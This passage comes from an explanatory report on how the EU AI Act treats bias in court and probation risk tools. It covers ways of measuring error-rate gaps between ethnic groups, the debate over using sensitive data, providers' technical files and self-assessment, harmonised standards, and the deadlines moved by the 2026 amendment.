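A survey lets people describe their own ethnicity, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 members of a minority did not reoffend, and the tool wrongly classed 300 of them as high risk. If only 30% of those 300 reply, perhaps because they distrust the authorities, and 60% of the other 700 do, the provider receives 90 answers from the first group and 420 from the second. The false positive rate among respondents is about 18%, while the rate for all 1,000 is 30%.

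Self-description can also differ from how others see a person. A man may call himself Dutch while police officers treat him as Moroccan, and a survey would then record any bias against him under the wrong group. Van Bekkum reports that scholars have long debated whether to use self-description or fixed criteria, and considers both compatible with human rights.

A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, could match the tool's scores with its own population records and return only a table of totals, so the provider would never see an individual's ethnicity. But population registers often record where people and their parents were born rather than their ethnicity. Such a register may count the grandchildren of immigrants as part of the majority, which can make a real gap look smaller. Statistics offices also tend to withhold figures for very small groups to protect privacy.

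Guessing ethnicity from names usually shrinks the gap too. Take 1,000 minority and 4,000 majority members who did not reoffend, with true false positive rates of 40% and 20%. A program recognises 70% of the minority by name and wrongly assigns 5% of the majority to it. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the risk scores, the results are:

| | People | Wrongly classed as high risk | False positive rate |
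|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the minority | 700 + 200 = 900 | 280 + 40 = 320 | 36% |
| Assigned to the majority | 300 + 3,800 = 4,100 | 120 + 760 = 880 | 21% |

The true gap of 20 percentage points now looks like 14. A gap found this way is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that the tool is fair.

Guessing ethnicity from addresses can exaggerate the gap in error rates between ethnic groups if the tool also uses addresses. Suppose the false positive rate is 40% in the eastern district and 20% elsewhere, whatever a person's ethnicity. If 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority live in the east, the true rates are 36% and 24%, a gap of 12 points. A provider that treated everyone in the east as minority and everyone else as majority would report a gap of 20 points. Guessing probably doesn't avoid the legal conditions for using ethnicity data, because an inferred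 ethnicity is still information about a person's ethnic origin.

Encrypted computation lets several bodies calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose three courts have 12, 7 and 9 wrongly flagged minority defendants and want to know only the total. The first court splits its 12 into random numbers that add up to 12, such as 50, −61 and 23, and sends one to each of three computers. The second court sends −20, 40 and −13, and the third sends 31, −5 and −17. Each computer adds the three numbers it receives, which gives 61, −26 and −7. These sums add up to the total, 28, and no computer has learned any court's figure.

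More elaborate versions can match one body's ethnicity records with another's risk scores. The arithmetic adds no error, but nobody can check the matched records for mistakes. If one file has "El Amrani" and the other "Elamrani", the match may fail, which would leave that person out of the test. This will happen more often to people whose names clerks spell in several ways.

The choice of method also affects whether a provider may use Article 4a. If a statistics office can supply a reliable anonymous table, the provider will struggle to show that it needs to collect its own ethnicity data to detect bias. It may still need that data to correct the bias, since reweighing the training data requires knowing which group each record belongs to.

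### The case for and against the exception

Van Bekkum's main argument for the exception is that data protection and equality are both fundamental rights, and a complete ban on using sensitive data sacrifices equality to data protection. Developers with sensitive data might have prevented many past scandals. Van Bekkum also describes a Dutch dating app that had to correct its algorithm to prevent discrimination but could not use the 2024 exception, because dating apps are not high-risk. OxRec is a similar example from criminal justice, since the probation service had no figures to check whether the tool was biased against any ethnic group.

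Civil society groups still opposed the extension after the EU restored strict necessity. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations, argues that Article 4a will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also warns that AI tools can easily re-identify people in pseudonymised data. This risk is serious for court records, because a date, an offence and an age may be enough to find someone in a news report.

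EDRi also sees a gap in oversight, because most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to systems outside the high-risk class. Data protection authorities narrow this gap by supervising all processing under Article 4a. But the article does not require providers to notify them, so they may not know which companies to inspect.

*AI Omnibus*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, objects that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to deal with discrimination by algorithms. This is true of remedies, since the Dutch probation service could remove neighbourhood from OxRec without knowing anyone's ethnicity. But without ethnicity data, it could not tell whether the change had made the errors more equal across ethnic groups. For a tool that can affect a person's freedom, that is a strong reason to allow testing with such data. The case is much weaker for software that only sorts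 claims by type, where a mistake usually does little harm and a leak of ethnicity data could do more harm than the bias.

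## How a provider shows compliance: self-assessment, standards and deadlines

The provider of a court tool assesses its own system, declares that it complies and keeps the evidence in case an authority asks for it. No outside body has to approve the tool before judges use it. The hypothetical company with the tenancy tool would therefore have to turn its memos, logs and test results into a file that an inspector could follow years later. It would have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and the European standards on bias and datasets meant to guide it are still drafts.

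### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. On data and bias, the file must include:

- datasheets on the training data, covering their origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the main characteristics of the validation and testing data;
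- the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impacts, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the system's accuracy for the particular groups on whom courts will use it, as well as overall;
- any pre-trained system from another company, and how the provider used or changed it.

The fourth item stops a provider from relying on a single average. If the tenancy tool matched the judge's ruling in 85% of all test cases but only 70% of those with an interpreter, the file would have to contain both figures. The provider only has to show the file to the authorities, so the court would not normally see it. The court would receive the instructions for use, which must give performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

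Small companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design. The July 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-cap" companies, those with fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many makers of court software would probably qualify. For them, the level of detail in the form's questions about data may matter more than the wording of Annex IV.

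### Self-assessment and the declaration

The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how it develops, tests and maintains its product. Article 17 requires these to cover data management, from collection and labelling to storage, and to set out who is responsible for what.

For every use in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes an assessment by "internal control". The provider carries out three checks:

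1. The quality management system meets Article 17.
2. The technical file shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data.
3. The actual development process and the plan for monitoring after release match the file.

The third check could reveal a mismatch between documentation and code like the one in PATTERN. The provider then takes responsibility for compliance by signing an EU declaration of conformity, and adds the CE marking. It must keep the file and the declaration for ten years.

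Self-assessment is cheap, and the people doing it know the data. But the procedure does not require them to be independent of the developers, and they may share the developers' mistaken assumptions. The Dutch probation service used OxRec with swapped formulas for seven years, apparently in good faith. The Commission can require outside assessment for other Annex III uses. Until it does, a court could demand an independent test in its purchasing contract.

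A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but a change that it planned and assessed from the start does not count as a substantial modification. For example, the tenancy company could write into its file that it will retrain the tool every January and release the new version only if the gap in error rates between groups has not grown. It could then retrain the tool without repeating the whole assessment.

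### Registration and monitoring after release

Before release, the provider registers the system in an EU database. The entry for the tenancy tool would be public and would briefly describe the data it uses and how it works. Reoffending scores belong to the law enforcement part of Annex III, so their entries go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The provider leaves the description of data and logic out of these entries. The public entry for OxRec in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives the person being scored more information than the EU database will.

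Providers that claim the exemption in Article 6(3) must register too. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), no longer requires them to summarise their reasons. A journalist could still see which condition a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied.

After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Law enforcement bodies do not have to share sensitive operational data for this monitoring, which could leave the provider of a tool that predicts reoffending without the outcome data it needs to recheck the tool's calibration. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

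### What the court must add

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A court that scanned tenants' handwritten letters so badly that the software missed half the text would risk breaching this rule, even if the provider's training data were good.

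Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Under Article 27, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what specific harms it could cause, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They send the results to the supervisory authority. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which deployers will have to use once it is final. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

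The court will depend heavily on what the provider tells it, but it knows its own cases better than the provider does. In the tenancy company's data, 9% of tenants in contested cases needed an interpreter. A court where the share is 25% would have good reason to ask for separate results for these tenants before it signs a contract.

### Inspectors and fines

Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. For law enforcement and the administration of justice, each country must appoint as its market surveillance authority either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The authority can demand the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. It can also obtain the source code if it needs it to assess compliance and other tests have not been enough.

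The July 2026 amendment made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It made an exception for the administration of justice, so a drafting assistant for judges stays under national supervision even if the same company makes both the assistant and the model.

Supervision must not affect the independence of judges or interfere with their judicial work. An authority could inspect the tenancy company's 5,000 rulings and order the company to correct the tool. But the authority could not decide that a judge was wrong to follow the tool in a particular case, which is a matter for an appeal court. A request for logs of which judges followed which suggestions is harder to classify. The logs would be excellent evidence of a feedback loop, but judges could reasonably object to an outside body using them to study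 how they decide.

Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. Under the 2024 text, they could ask the provider directly. Under the amended Article 77, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. Companies then deal with one authority, but an equality body investigating a biased tool has to wait for that authority to act "without undue delay". If the documents are insufficient, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

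A provider that breaches the data requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps. For a company with 600 employees and a turnover of €120 million, the change reduced the maximum fine from €15 million to €3.6 million.

Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. If national law exempts them, a probation service that builds its own tool could be ordered to fix or withdraw it, but not fined. National law also sets the penalty for skipping the fundamental rights assessment required by Article 27, because the Act does not include that duty in its list of those that carry a maximum fine of €15 million.

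### How a standard creates a presumption of compliance

A provider can choose how to meet the Act's requirements, but if it builds a system to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission requests the standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. The Commission then reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, which is when the presumption takes effect.

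If a cited standard specified how providers should test for bias and the tenancy company followed it, an authority that found the testing inadequate would have to show that the company had departed from the standard or that the presumption was wrong in this case. The presumption would not settle whether the tool breaches discrimination law. Without a standard, the company has to describe and defend its own method in the technical file.

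EN 18286, on quality management, is the only one of the planned standards that has been both published and cited by the Commission. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard will not help much with biased data, because a provider that follows it can show that it has procedures for handling data, but not that the data are good enough. In the October 2025 draft, the clause on data management took up less than a page, according to the contents list reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

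Two other standards are meant to cover that. The first, prEN 18283, deals with assessing and treating bias. Its scope includes bias from algorithm design as well as from data, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, so it could fill part of the gap that Meding criticised in the Act. The second, prEN 18284, covers creating and managing datasets. It defines ways to measure how representative, relevant, complete and correct they are, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*.

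In July 2026 the bias and dataset drafts were both with the Commission, and Danish Standards expected public consultations in September (*Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026). Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026) reports that the bias draft opened for comment in October. It is unclear whether the dataset draft followed. Neither draft gives a provider any presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it.

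### Technical committees and questions of rights

Napolitano argues that the bias standard's idea of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means, and that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power. The draft's scope gives this worry some support because it includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text lets the provider specify which bias is unwanted, the tenancy company could choose a comparison that shows no gap and still gain the presumption of conformity.

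The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made a broader complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It objected that JTC 21's minutes and its members' affiliations are secret and that large technology companies dominate the work. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, added in the letter that opened the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the committee would have to make discretionary choices about protecting fundamental rights as well as technical choices.

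The European Commission replied that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that national governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. It had already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, as a basis for Article 17, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense. The Commission's checklist also requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. Equinet, the network of equality bodies, takes part.

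That figure is hard to check because the committee's member list does not show professional affiliations. It also does not measure members' influence, and an "independent" expert may have industry clients. None of the groups the Commission names represents defendants or courts. The Commission's review is a better safeguard, but it is also limited. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements, and Article 10 sets no measure of fairness for judging the standard.

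On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She considered the Commission's review meaningful but suggested ways the Commission could encourage more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

Public comment may also come too late to change the first edition. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a draft with a positive result in public consultation could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. EN 18286 still went through a final vote. If the bias standard skips that vote and an equality body has objected to its scope, providers could gain the presumption of conformity under the wording the body opposed.

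### The July 2026 amendment and the new dates

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends dozens of the Act's provisions. Many of the changes have little to do with courts, such as new bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. A change to Article 4 affects everyone who uses AI at work. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

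The biggest change for court tools is that the duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to when standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final text fixes the date, so the duties will apply even if the bias standard is unfinished.

Systems already in use get more time under Article 111(2). A high-risk system that enters service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Dutch inspectorate's reading of the 2030 deadline for OxRec was therefore correct, and the amendment did not alter it. What did change is the cut-off for counting as an existing system, which used to be 2 August 2026:

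| System, if its design does not change | Must comply under the 2024 text | Must comply under the amended text |
|---|---|---|
| OxRec, in use since 2018 | By 2 August 2030 | By 2 August 2030 |
| Court tool released in March 2027 | On release | By 2 August 2030 |
| Court tool released in January 2028 | On release | On release |
| Tool for private arbitrators released in March 2027 | On release | No deadline |

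The rule on design changes may discourage providers from fixing biased tools. If the probation service removes neighbourhood and income from OxRec and refits the model in 2028, the whole Act could apply to the tool at once, whereas the service would have until 2030 to comply if it left the biased version unchanged. It can avoid this by finishing the redesign before December 2027.

### Arguments for and against the delay

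Supporters of the delay could point out that by the original date, 2 August 2026, the Commission had not cited any standards for the Act. Companies would have had to guess what authorities would accept, and perhaps redo the work later. In the regulation's recitals, the European Parliament and Council also mention delays in setting up national authorities, and rules give little protection if nobody is ready to enforce them.

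The extra time may be barely enough. EN 18286 took about a year to go from consultation draft to citation. If the bias standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around October 2027, two months before the duties begin.

The case against the delay is that Article 10 has been public since 2024 and does not depend on standards. A provider can count missing values by group or work through 20 invented cases by hand without instructions from a European committee. During the delay, any errors harm people facing eviction or prison. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

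The 16-month postponement was defensible while the standards were missing, but the longer exemption for newly released tools is much harder to justify. If a court starts using a tool in March 2027, the tool does not have to comply until August 2030, almost three years after the duties begin for new systems. The EU could have moved the start date to December 2027 and kept the old cut-off of August 2026 for existing systems. Tools released between those dates would then have had to comply as soon as the duties applied.
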